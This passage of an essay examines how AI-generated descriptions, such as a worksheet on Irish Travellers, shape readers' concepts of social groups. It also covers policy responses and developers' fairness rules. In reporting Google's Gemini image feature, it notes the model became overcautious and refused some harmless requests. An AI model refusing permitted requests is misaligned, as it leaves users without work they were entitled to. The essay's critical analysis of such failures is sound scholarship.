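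An ordinary assistant may offer less suitable words. In the bachelor's thesis *Unheard and Misunderstood*, Zhang (2025) had GPT-4o write first-person accounts of life with ADHD and compared them with Reddit posts by people who have it. Zhang found recurring problems in the generated accounts, such as cutting short the narrator's point of view and replacing personal ways of talking with a more conventional style. Zhang took the categories from the theory of epistemic injustice and applied them by judgement, so the thesis is weak evidence of how common these problems are, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, the risk it describes is real. People who have no word for their experience are poorly placed to reject the first one they are given. If the autistic woman describes herself to an assistant and gets back a list of deficits, the assistant has given her the sort of concept that Falbo says crowds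 out better ones.

The Traveller girl could also ask an assistant about the guard. If it tells her that she felt unwelcome, the shop's manager will conclude very little when she repeats that to him. He will find her complaint harder to ignore if she can say that this may be discrimination and that Irish equality law protects Travellers by name, because the assistant has told her so.

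## How generated descriptions change shared concepts

The girl's classmates got their idea of Travellers from somewhere, and people now get such ideas partly from generated text. A worksheet that leaves a good concept unused does limited damage, because other people can still use the concept. But if enough people read much the same description, the concept itself may change, and then even pupils who never saw the worksheet will mean something slightly different by "Traveller".

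### Beliefs and prototypes

A pupil who reads on a generated worksheet that the Irish state recognised Travellers as an ethnic group in 2017 gains a belief, which they may never think about again outside a quiz. But if the pupil hears a year later that a Traveller family is moving in next door and immediately pictures a horse in the garden, the worksheet has also changed their concept of Travellers, which they use without trying.

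In *Engineering Social Concepts*, Neufeld (2024) draws the distinction by defining a concept, in the psychological sense, as the information that comes to mind quickly and automatically when people classify something or draw conclusions about it. Someone who learns that there are 12.4 billion tables on the planet has a new belief about tables but the same concept, because seeing a table will bring to mind that tables have legs and a top, but not how many there are.

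Much of this default information forms a prototype, the typical member that comes to mind. In a tradition that goes back to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, a feature belongs to the prototype if it is common in the category, distinctive of it, or both:

- common: P(feature | category) is high
- distinctive: P(category | feature) is high

Suppose that six in every 1,000 people in Ireland are Travellers, and that 10% of Travellers keep horses, compared with 1% of settled people. Keeping horses is then uncommon among Travellers and not very distinctive of them, since about 94% of the people who keep horses are settled. But a child who knows Travellers only from worksheets will see them with horses nearly every time, and will form a prototype of Travellers that includes horses.

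For generated text to change a shared concept in this way, several things have to happen in turn:

1. People read generated descriptions of a group, or write with a model's help.
2. Their beliefs about the group change, or their prototype does, and the change lasts.
3. They pass it on in their own speech and writing.
4. Developers train later models on that writing and on generated text.

There is little doubt about the first link. According to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text. However, there seems to be no good estimate of how much of what people read about any particular group comes from a model.

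### Writing with a slanted assistant

The best-known evidence for the second link comes from a study of writers rather than readers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant the researchers had configured to argue one side. A separate group of 500 judges rated the opinions in the posts. The assistant's slant affected what people wrote and shifted their answers in a survey afterwards.

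*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which attitudes again moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own views. Warnings made no difference, although Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "we told people before, and after, to be careful".

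These experiments are large and their results are consistent, but they don't transfer easily to the worksheet, because the researchers deliberately biased their assistants and nobody did that to the one in Cork. Ordinary models are still biased on some subjects. *IssueBench* (2025) measures this with 2.49 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues. On a subset of 20 issues, every model tested leaned in the same direction. Ordinary bias is probably weaker than deliberate bias, though, so its effect may be weaker too.

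An opinion on the death penalty is also a poor measure of a concept, because someone can change their opinion without changing what they mean by "death penalty". The experiments therefore show that attitudes changed, but not whether anything that people retrieve by default changed.

People who only read may be harder to influence. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a language model replaced the emotive words in partisan news with milder synonyms without changing the story. This had no detectable effect on how conservative readers perceived the articles. A second experiment made readers more receptive to the other side's news, but the models overestimated how well their edits would work. A company that uses its model to predict whether a gentler worksheet would change pupils' minds will probably get an overly optimistic answer.

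### First impressions of men and women

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on gender with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose traits from a short list to match their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored how strongly people associate each trait with men or women, so the researchers could measure how closely each participant's choices followed the stereotypes. After 24 faces, participants judged 24 more with advice they believed came from an AI. One group received advice that always matched the stereotypes, while another received advice that always recommended masculine traits for women and feminine traits for men.

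Stereotypical advice made people's choices more stereotypical, and counter-stereotypical advice reversed their original bias. In the second experiment, with 191 people, choices were 46% as stereotyped as the advice when it was stereotypical, and 29% as counter-stereotyped as the advice when it was counter-stereotypical. Allan and colleagues conclude that challenges to a stereotype spread less well than reinforcements of it.

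That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because people leaned towards the stereotypes to begin with. Counter-stereotypical advice had to overcome that lean first, so it may have moved people just as far as stereotypical advice did. People followed counter-stereotypical advice less often when the face was a man's, which is better evidence of resistance.

In the last two experiments, the advice was a description of about 30 words written by GPT-3.5, and the results were similar. These descriptions made counter-stereotypical advice more persuasive than a list of traits had. But in all four experiments the advice stayed on the screen while people chose, so they may have just followed it. Nobody checked whether they thought of women any differently the next day.

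In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested people after the AI's output was no longer in view, though with pictures instead of text. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. They then had 100 people repeatedly choose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. Each set showed a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. Before seeing the generated pictures, people chose the white man 32.4% of the time, and afterwards 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure fell slightly.

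This is the closest thing to a measured change in a prototype, and brief glimpses of the pictures were enough to produce it. But the change was six percentage points, and the researchers measured it immediately after the glimpses, so it may have worn off within hours.

Generated text can also influence readers in ways that help a group. People with opioid addiction face a lot of contempt. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) compared readers of a model's replies with readers of replies by people and a control group. Some participants read a single batch, and others read over a longer period. The study found that the model's replies can reduce stigma. It measured attitudes to addiction, to its treatment and to the people who have it, a topic closer to the worksheet than the death penalty is.

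None of these experiments tested whether generated text about an ethnic minority changes what comes to readers' minds weeks later, so the second link remains a reasonable guess for Travellers.

### From readers back to models

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States do writing tasks that drew on their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western styles, changing both what they wrote and how they wrote it. They also saved Americans more time than Indians. So even when members of a group describe their own lives, a model can make the description more like an outsider's.

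*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports that, among 10,017 readers in the United Kingdom, AI assistance made writers and their opinions seem more alike. If Traveller activists use the same assistant for their letters to newspapers, readers may conclude that all Travellers think the same.

There is less evidence about speech. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that chatbot phrases such as "sounds good" increasingly appear in daily conversation. This is a weak example because people said "sounds good" long before chatbots did. People can also pick up a phrase without adopting a new concept.

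As for the last link, developers clearly train models on generated text. The filter for Olmo 3, described earlier, favours web pages that resemble chatbot conversations, and some developers build preference pairs from another model's answers. It is much less clear whether this makes descriptions of groups worse with each generation of models.

Glickman and Sharot tested the whole feedback loop, from people to a model and back to people, but only for judgements of faces. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. New participants then worked alongside the network and answered each set before seeing its answer. Their "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 61.4% by the last block. When people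 replaced the network, the bias did not grow. Participants who thought the network was another person also picked up its bias, but less of it.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it called every set sad. A program that has to pick one answer is right most often if it always chooses the more common label. A language model that samples words in proportion to their probability would say "sad" 53% of the time, which would not amplify the bias. Preference training pushes models towards a single answer, so their descriptions of groups probably amplify bias, but less than this network did.

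A little arithmetic shows what the outcome depends on. Let s be the share of existing descriptions of Travellers that mention horses. If models write a share g of the next round of descriptions and mention horses a times as often as the text they learned from, while human writers mention them at a rate h, then

next s = (1 − g) × h + g × a × s

Suppose that half of existing descriptions mention horses, that models write 30% of new ones, and that models mention horses 1.3 times as often as the descriptions they learn from (a = 1.3). If human writers go on mentioning horses half the time, the share levels off at about 57%. If they repeat the proportions they read (h = s), it reaches 84% after six rounds and keeps rising toward 100%. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each model learns only from the latest round, but the contrast doesn't depend much on these details. The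 share keeps rising when human writers have no source except text.

In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) describes a "runaway feedback loop" in which biased data come to look like an accurate reflection of reality. By this reasoning, that is unlikely for a group like women, whom every writer knows at first hand, but more of a danger for Travellers, whom many settled writers have never spoken to.

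### When text is most of the environment

If prototypes follow the statistics of what people encounter, improvements to them won't last unless those statistics change too. Neufeld gives the example of pit bulls, which people associate with aggression because of dogs they have met, news reports and what other people tell them. If a campaign got everyone to think of pit bulls as friendly but the reports stayed the same, the old association would soon come back. On this view, campaigners should change what people encounter instead of trying to change their concepts directly.

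But "the world" here includes news reports and other people's testimony. The evidence that reaches people shapes the concept, and the dogs themselves are only one source of it. Once generated text makes up much of that evidence, a company can change the evidence without any Traveller behaving differently. If all Travellers gave up horses, the prototype might still include horses. The text could also become kinder to Travellers while publicans went on refusing to serve them.

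Neufeld argues that, in addition to prototypes, concepts contain information about causes. People may think of both male and female professors as clever and hard-working, but research that Neufeld cites suggests that they see cleverness as a result of hard work only in the women. They can therefore see a lazy professor as clever only if the professor is a man.

People who think aggression is in a pit bull's nature will want to ban the breed, while people who blame irresponsible owners will want rules for owners. Both explanations fit the same record of bites, so a new explanation can persist where a new statistic would be rejected. But a new explanation has to overcome a bias, because people tend to prefer explanations based on a thing's inherent features. When asked why orange juice is a popular breakfast drink, for example, they think of its nutrients before a surplus of oranges in the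 twentieth century.

This makes the last sentence of the worksheet more important than the mention of horses. The clause "find it hard to fit in with modern life" places the cause in Travellers themselves. If a company deleted the horses but kept that clause, the worst part of the concept would remain. Later evidence might not correct it, because people fit new facts to the causes they already believe in. A pupil who meets a Traveller doctor, for example, can decide that this one managed to fit in.

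Two results fit Neufeld's emphasis on explanation, although neither study was designed to test it. Swapping emotive words in the news had no effect when the structure of the argument stayed the same, and GPT-3.5's explanations made counter-stereotypical advice more persuasive.

### Using models to expose and revise prototypes

Conceptual engineering means assessing and deliberately revising concepts. Astronomers did this when they revised the concept of a planet to exclude Pluto. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir argue in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that language models can help with such work by exposing biased prototypes and spreading better ones.

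One can treat a prototype as a set of weights, for instance 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow for the colour of apples. If a model completes "Apples are the color" with those probabilities, that is evidence of how the people who wrote its training text think of apples. A model's tendency to call nurses "she" likewise reveals a prototype that no dictionary would record. People still mistake male nurses for doctors, even though everyone agrees that a man can be a nurse.

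Rudolph and colleagues suggest that developers who reduce bias in a model's output may also change its users' prototypes. They are less pessimistic than Neufeld about changing what people associate with a group, and see work on causes as a complement to that effort. They reason that better media portrayals influence audiences, so better generated text probably will too. This is a prediction, and they add that changing what a model writes does not by itself change anybody's concepts.

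The two uses conflict, because a model is useful as a mirror of shared concepts only until its developers start correcting it. Recent models made most of their invented American chief executives women, as described earlier, but this doesn't mean that most people now picture a woman. Anyone studying what people picture has to use a model from before preference training. For Travellers, such a model would mainly show what settled people think of them, which is arguably the prototype that most needs exposing.

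Somebody also has to decide what the better prototype is. Roughly 85% of American nurses were women in 2017. A model that made 95% of its nurses women would be inaccurate, but a company might want even fewer than the accurate 85%, because that figure reflects social conditions that could change. Even where a difference between groups is stable, judging an individual by it can be unfair, as when a coach turns down a tall woman because women are shorter on average. No debiasing technique can settle such questions. Rudolph and colleagues point out that developers settle them case by case, when they choose which associations to target and write the rules for raters. They rightly worry that very few companies are in a position to make these choices.

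### Do models already engineer concepts?

In a July conference talk, the philosopher Lena Wang (2026) argued that models not only reinforce existing pictures of groups but also change how groups are represented, which makes them "conceptual engineers". She says that when certain models make predictions, they construct social concepts that differ from human ones, because developers face unavoidable trade-offs when building the models. These concepts, she argues, can then replace people's own, and even change who people are by changing how they think of themselves.

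A model that sorts people could change a shared concept. For example, a housing department might buy software to predict which tenants are "vulnerable". To make the predictions workable, the developers would use the records they have and choose a cut-off. Within a few years, officials might use "vulnerable" to mean a household above the cut-off, and a family below it would have trouble explaining why it needs help.

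The argument carries over directly only where a language model classifies people or text, as when a guardrail classifies sentences about transgender people as sexual or not. An assistant that writes worksheets doesn't classify anyone, and it uses "Traveller" for the same people everyone else does. For ordinary prose like this, the argument has to be about prototypes instead of categories.

Some evidence suggests that models can go beyond reinforcement and produce portraits of groups that nobody held before. In *More of the Same*, models generated many women engineers and described them as "empowered". This is unlikely to simply reflect the engineering profession or old web text, since developers had probably intervened. The portrayal of minorities as polite, resilient and close-knit may also be partly new. There is little evidence for the second link, that these portraits replace the ones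 people already hold.

The term "engineer" also gives the model too much credit. Conceptual engineers find fault with a concept and propose another, and nobody did that for "empowered". The developers wanted more women in the model's descriptions, and the adjective came along as a side effect. The people who wrote the raters' guidelines fit the term better than the model does.

### Settling what people had left open

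Some concepts are useful because people haven't agreed on what they mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a model meets a term that has several legitimate meanings and picks one, bypassing the arguments through which people normally work out what it should mean. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. A yes-or-no answer hides the fact that some books are borderline cases, such as the Bible, which has passages that hint at such acts.

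Terms for social groups are often open in this way. Irish equality law describes Travellers as people identified, by themselves and by others, as sharing a history, culture and traditions. It doesn't specify how many Traveller grandparents a person needs. If a woman who grew up in a flat in Limerick and has a settled father asks an assistant whether she is a Traveller, a good answer would tell her that people disagree, and a current assistant may well do so. The risk is greater when a researcher has a model sort 400 interviews, including hers, into "Traveller" and "settled". The model then puts her in one category, and later studies may treat that label as fact.

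People also settle the meanings of words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more when models do it. Models are so cheap and convenient that one tendency affects a huge number of questions. Users tend to take a model's answer as final, where they might argue with a person's. And a model's choice of meaning usually comes without the reasons and right of appeal that a court would provide. An early choice can also become the default as other people build on it, and umbrella terms may stop uniting the people they cover. For example, "disabled people" brings together people who would define disability quite differently, and a single official definition could split them.

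Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful, so they don't object to every choice. Their argument is conceptual and rests on examples. When researchers had several models apply rules for AI behaviour, the models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit. But when asked for "unbiased" answers, models consistently ignored differences between groups, even where fairness might require noticing them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to both results. They think disagreement shows that the term's meaning is open, which agreement would only hide. Their position is consistent because they object to a program making the choice at all, but it also means that agreement between models could never show that the problem had gone away.

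An assistant that takes "unbiased" to mean ignoring differences between groups may leave halting sites out of a worksheet on housing. A Traveller pupil who lives on one would then find no home like their own in the lesson.

### Ordinary change and wrongful change

Concepts of social groups have always changed without anyone planning it. Suppose that over fifty years people stop picturing pensioners as frail and start picturing them as active. A frail pensioner may then find that others expect too much of him. He has lost something, but it would be odd to say that English speakers have wronged him. No group owns the ideas that other people have of it, so they don't need its permission to think of it differently.

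So an unwelcome effect isn't enough for a wrong, and a wrong doesn't require intention. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes a hypothetical company that makes its assistant more hopeful in political conversations. The setting is the same for everyone, but earlier training has flagged some communities' anger about policing as abusive, so the assistant plays down that anger more than anger about taxes. The company only wanted a more cheerful product, but those communities' accounts of what happened to them now carry less weight.

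They seem to have a complaint that the frail pensioner lacks, partly because the change makes it harder for them to get others to understand a grievance, and partly because they had no chance to resist the change. Outsiders couldn't see that the company had changed a setting. When a picture of pensioners spreads through conversation and advertising, by contrast, pensioners can laugh at it, write letters and refuse to live up to it. Ramsoomair, borrowing a term from Medina, calls this kind of resistance epistemic friction, and argues that models reduce it by smoothing over disagreement.

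Control also matters, because a company can change what its assistant writes, whereas no single speaker could have stopped a shift to which a million speakers each contributed a little. The larger the share of a change that comes through one assistant, the less it resembles ordinary linguistic change.

It is harder to say whether a group is wronged when generated descriptions improve how people see it. If generated replies make readers kinder to people with opioid addiction, those people have probably not been wronged, even though nobody consulted them. They might still object to a company having the power to change what the public thinks of them, since the next change could make readers less kind. Their objection would be just as valid if the company never misused that power.

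Most real cases will be less clear. Suppose an assistant stops mentioning nomadic life in its descriptions of Travellers after an update, because raters found the older answers stereotypical. Every sentence in the new descriptions is accurate, and many Travellers are pleased with them. Ten years later, a family applies for a place on a halting site, and a young official who learned about Travellers from these descriptions at school can't see why they would want one. If Traveller organisations had warned the company that this was happening, the family has a fair complaint against it. If nobody noticed, including the company, the harm to the family is much closer to that of ordinary change, and their best hope is to explain to the official why they want the place.

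## What a fair description of a group would be

An assistant that stops mentioning nomadic life may please its raters and many Travellers, and still describe Travellers badly. To call any description bad, though, a critic needs some idea of a good one. Critics of generated text appeal to at least four standards: a description should match the facts, match an ideal, match how members describe themselves, or present the range of views. These invented versions of the worksheet paragraph follow one standard each:

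| Standard | Paragraph |
|---|---|
| Facts | About six in every thousand people in Ireland are Irish Travellers. Most live in houses. On average they leave school earlier than other people and are more often out of work. |
| Ideal | Irish Travellers are nurses, mechanics, barristers and boxers. Traveller and settled children learn together and visit each other's homes. |
| Members' own account | Travellers describe themselves as a proud people with their own language and customs. Family comes first, and many feel they are nomads even if they have always lived in a house. |
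| Range of views | Traveller organisations blame discrimination for the problems Travellers have at school and at work. Some settled people blame Travellers for keeping apart. |

The factual version says that Travellers leave school early. The ideal version omits this because it describes how Travellers might live if nobody held them back. Many Travellers would omit it from their own version too, though those campaigning for better schools might insist on including it. The members' version also contains a phrase very like "strong family values", which was a cliché when the assistant wrote it unprompted.

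### Facts about an unjust past

The usual objection to the factual standard is that facts can reflect past injustice. For example, the figure on early school leaving probably reflects the old separate classes for Traveller children. A defender of the standard can answer that the existence of those classes is also a fact, so the worksheet only needs more facts.

That works where people know the causes and agree on them. As a working definition, Kay and colleagues count a statement as true if adequate evidence can verify it or if the relevant social groups robustly agree on it. The figure on early leaving easily meets this definition. The claim that discrimination explains most of the early leaving is harder to verify, and Travellers and settled people don't agree about it. A cautious assistant might therefore give the figure without a cause, and the pupils will then supply one themselves.

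The facts can rule a sentence out, but they can't decide which true sentences deserve a place in a short paragraph.

### An ideal where people wanted facts

In February 2024, Google withdrew the Gemini assistant's feature for generating images of people, three weeks after launching it. One user had asked for a German soldier in 1943 and received images of racially diverse soldiers, according to an August 2024 NBC Los Angeles report on Google's plan to bring the feature back.

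Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

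Showing a diverse set of people was a reasonable ideal for pictures of football players, since there is no fact about what an imaginary footballer looks like, but a picture of the German army in 1943 can be historically inaccurate. Showing its soldiers as diverse also hides how the Nazi state treated people who weren't white, so an ideal meant to help minorities obscured a wrong against them.

Raghavan's remedy is to show a range when the request is open, and to be accurate when it specifies a kind of person or a historical setting. This fixes the problem with the soldiers but helps less with the worksheet. One of his examples is "a Black teacher in a classroom". Accuracy requires the teacher to be Black, but it doesn't determine whether the classroom is shabby or the teacher looks tired. The request from the teacher in Cork likewise specified Travellers but didn't determine whether to mention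 horses.

People also disagree about ideals. For the Irish officials who wanted to absorb Travellers in the 1960s, the ideal was that Travellers would live in houses and have ordinary jobs. The version in the table, with its nurses and barristers, is uncomfortably close to that, and it leaves out a family that wants a place on a halting site. A storyteller has to imagine Travellers one way or another, as the choice of baselines for fiction showed, but somebody's hopes shouldn't be presented as fact in a worksheet meant to inform pupils.

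### Members' own words

Letting Travellers describe themselves would avoid much of this, but Travellers disagree with one another, and a company that consults only one organisation in effect appoints it to represent them. Naming the source helps a little. If pupils read in the worksheet that a particular Traveller women's group sees family as central, they know whose view it is, and a Traveller who disagrees doesn't seem less of a Traveller. The assistant also has to find words that Travellers actually used, because if it invents them, it may produce what outsiders think Travellers would say, as models did when they answered as blind people.

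A description of Travellers often describes other people too, such as publicans who refuse to serve them. If every group had the final say on its own description, those publicans would presumably remove any mention of the refusals. So members' accounts should count most on what their group is called and what its customs mean to them, and less on who did what to whom.

### Views and slanders

A worksheet that presented every view would have to report that some people say Travellers are thieves, because some people do say it. Developers who favour a range of views usually limit that range. Anthropic says in its guidelines on political even-handedness that its assistant, Claude, should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. That condition would exclude the claim that the earth is flat, and probably the claim that Travellers are thieves.

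However, it matters whose consensus counts. Most settled people in 1960s Ireland may well have agreed that Travellers ought to settle down. If a group makes up six in every thousand people, all of its members can disagree without changing the national consensus. A limit that protects Travellers from one slander could therefore also exclude their own view of their history.

A better worksheet would probably use these standards for different jobs. It would keep to the facts, use members' accounts to help choose among them, and report rival views only where the evidence leaves a question open. It might read like this:

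> About six in every thousand people in Ireland are Irish Travellers. Some travel, but most live in houses. Irish schools used to teach some Traveller children in separate classes, and Traveller organisations say this is one reason many left school early. Some Travellers are proud of their horses, and others are tired of being asked about them.

Somebody still had to choose those sentences, and another Traveller might have chosen different ones.

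### A government asks for the facts

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order directing federal agencies about the language models they buy. The order cites one model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races.

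The order allows agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids slanting answers towards "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

At the signing, Trump said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself gives a better argument, which is that Americans of all ages will learn from AI, so a built-in slant could distort what they know. It also argues that a government can refuse to buy a product that sacrifices accuracy, even if it hesitates to regulate what companies sell to the public. A school can reasonably refuse to buy worksheets that sacrifice accuracy, too.

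The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued within days that the order would have the opposite effect, promoting censorship and making AI less reliable. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three allies later objected that developers can't tell from terms like "objectivity" what to build or how to measure it. If officials also choose the tests, they can press developers to make models that suit whoever is in power.

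The order also protects factual accuracy less than it appears to. Its definition of DEI covers suppressing facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Suppose an American teacher asks a model for a paragraph on Black homeowners. Federal agencies once marked Black neighbourhoods as poor risks for mortgages, and many historians would call that systemic racism. The order's truth-seeking principle seems to require the model to mention this history, but its definition of DEI gives a nervous developer a reason to avoid the concept that explains it.

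Supporters of the order can fairly reply that these concepts belong to contested theories, and that an assistant would be dogmatic if it explained every difference between groups by systemic racism. But then the explanation should depend on the evidence in each case. The order instead labels the concepts as ideology in advance for every case, and these are concepts that Black scholars and others developed to describe what had happened to them.

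The government has applied the order more mildly than its language suggested. The budget director's guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, help for users and a way to send feedback. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the guidance to its contracts.

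The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, took longer. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 again gave DEI as an example of dogma, MeriTalk reported. The final version, released at the end of September after two rounds of comments, drops most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first when users ask for facts. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's alert, predicts that formal rulemaking will follow.

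In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, welcomes the cuts as a sign that the original requirement was unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of EPIC's allies, thinks the final clause is less open to political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another ally, wants models tested for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

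The worksheet shows why that phrase is a problem. A teacher who asks who Travellers are hasn't asked about separate classes, so an official could call a sentence about those classes unsolicited and ideological. The same official would probably accept "find it hard to fit in with modern life" because it sounds like common sense, though it is also an opinion the teacher didn't ask for.

### What developers promise

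In their published rules, the leading developers mostly ask models to be accurate and to present a range of views. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, and to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Its constitution for Claude also includes the aim of being "fair and trustworthy" to people across the political spectrum, as quoted in learntechmaury's *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*.

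OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a public framework for how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists headings from the February 2025 edition, including "Uphold fairness", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the Spec also forbids models from steering users by stressing some perspectives and omitting others.

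These rules would be quite demanding if applied to groups. Few Travellers would recognise themselves in people who "find it hard to fit in", and a paragraph that mentions their difficulties but not the discrimination steers the reader by omission. But the companies wrote the rules largely with political arguments in mind and test them that way. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's own evaluation in November 2025 scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% for even-handedness, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. A model could score 100% on American politics and still describe Travellers as the worksheet does.

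The rule about neutral terms is hard to apply to contested identities, because the words are often part of the dispute. The executive order lists "transgenderism" among its ideological concepts. Many transgender people reject that word because it makes being transgender sound like a doctrine, while some of their opponents regard "trans woman" as loaded. An assistant can follow the usual rule of calling people what they call themselves, and say that others object, but there is no term that everybody accepts as neutral.

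The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes Anthropic's work on neutrality as an adjustment to political demands in the United States. That may be partly right, but a rule can be fair even if it was adopted for convenience.

Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, would give up on neutrality. Because everybody interprets the world from a particular standpoint, Lockwood wants developers to show whose knowledge a system encodes and let people contest it. Oddly, the executive order goes some way towards this, since it lets developers build in an ideological judgement if users can readily find out about it. Lockwood is right that no choice of facts is neutral, but openness alone isn't enough. The pictures of the soldiers of 1943 would still have been false if the company had announced its preference for diverse pictures.

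### What each remedy can repair

Kay and colleagues suggest a remedy for each of their four kinds of injustice: using AI to spot testimonial injustice at scale, watermarks and automatic fact-checking against deliberate fabrication, AI that helps people put neglected experiences into words, and fairer access to good systems. Fact-checking would do little to fix the worksheet, because few of its problems are factual errors.

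Broader training data helps most when a model doesn't know something. Lockwood cites diagnostic tools that missed liver disease in women twice as often as in men because the training data came mostly from men. More records from women should help, since each patient either has the disease or doesn't. Kay and colleagues mention Medina's distinction between groups that others fail to see and groups that others see but misunderstand. Travellers' memoirs and recorded interviews would help with the first problem. They would help less with the second if a quality filter scored the interviews low, or if raters kept preferring the familiar paragraph. Leading assistants can already explain what is wrong with "find it hard to fit in", so missing data is probably not their main problem.

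Community review is a good way to catch that kind of phrase. Two or three Travellers reading fifty generated paragraphs would notice it within minutes. But this review takes work, and Mollema describes Pohlhaus's complaint that institutions treat scholars from the global South as fountains of knowledge about their cultures and overlook the labour behind that knowledge. A company that asks Travellers to check its output should pay them and tell them what it changed. Companies are also unlikely to convene a panel for every small community in the world.

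**Steering prompts** are the easiest repair. A company can add a standing instruction that when the assistant mentions a group's disadvantages, it should also mention well-supported causes. This could change every worksheet overnight, but it can go wrong just as quickly, as Gemini's tuning did, if the company doesn't test it on requests where it shouldn't apply. Leaving the steering to users works only for those who already suspect a problem, and the teacher in Cork saw nothing wrong with the paragraph.

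Models built for particular languages could help with languages such as Akan, where leading models did worse than in English. But a local model also learns local prejudices. The Swedish model, for example, readily produced slurs, and a model trained mainly on Irish text would learn more about Travellers from the people who complain about them.

**Routes for complaint** can catch problems that everyone missed before release. The American guidance requires a way to complain, but only for government employees who use a model, and only about breaches of the two principles. A general inbox satisfies this requirement. The guidance doesn't provide a route for the people a model describes, and the executive order says that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

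Lockwood recalls that British officials defended an algorithm that marked down A-level pupils from poorer schools until protests forced them to acknowledge the damage. Those pupils had each received a grade they could protest about. Most Travellers will never see the worksheets, so a useful complaints route would have to accept a copy of a worksheet from anyone, including an organisation or a child's mother. The company could then count how often the fault occurs, change the model, count again and publish both figures.

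That would still leave thirty sheets in students' schoolbags. When a textbook publisher finds a bad mistake, it can send schools a correction slip. A company that sells an assistant to schools could do the same, since it also has their addresses.
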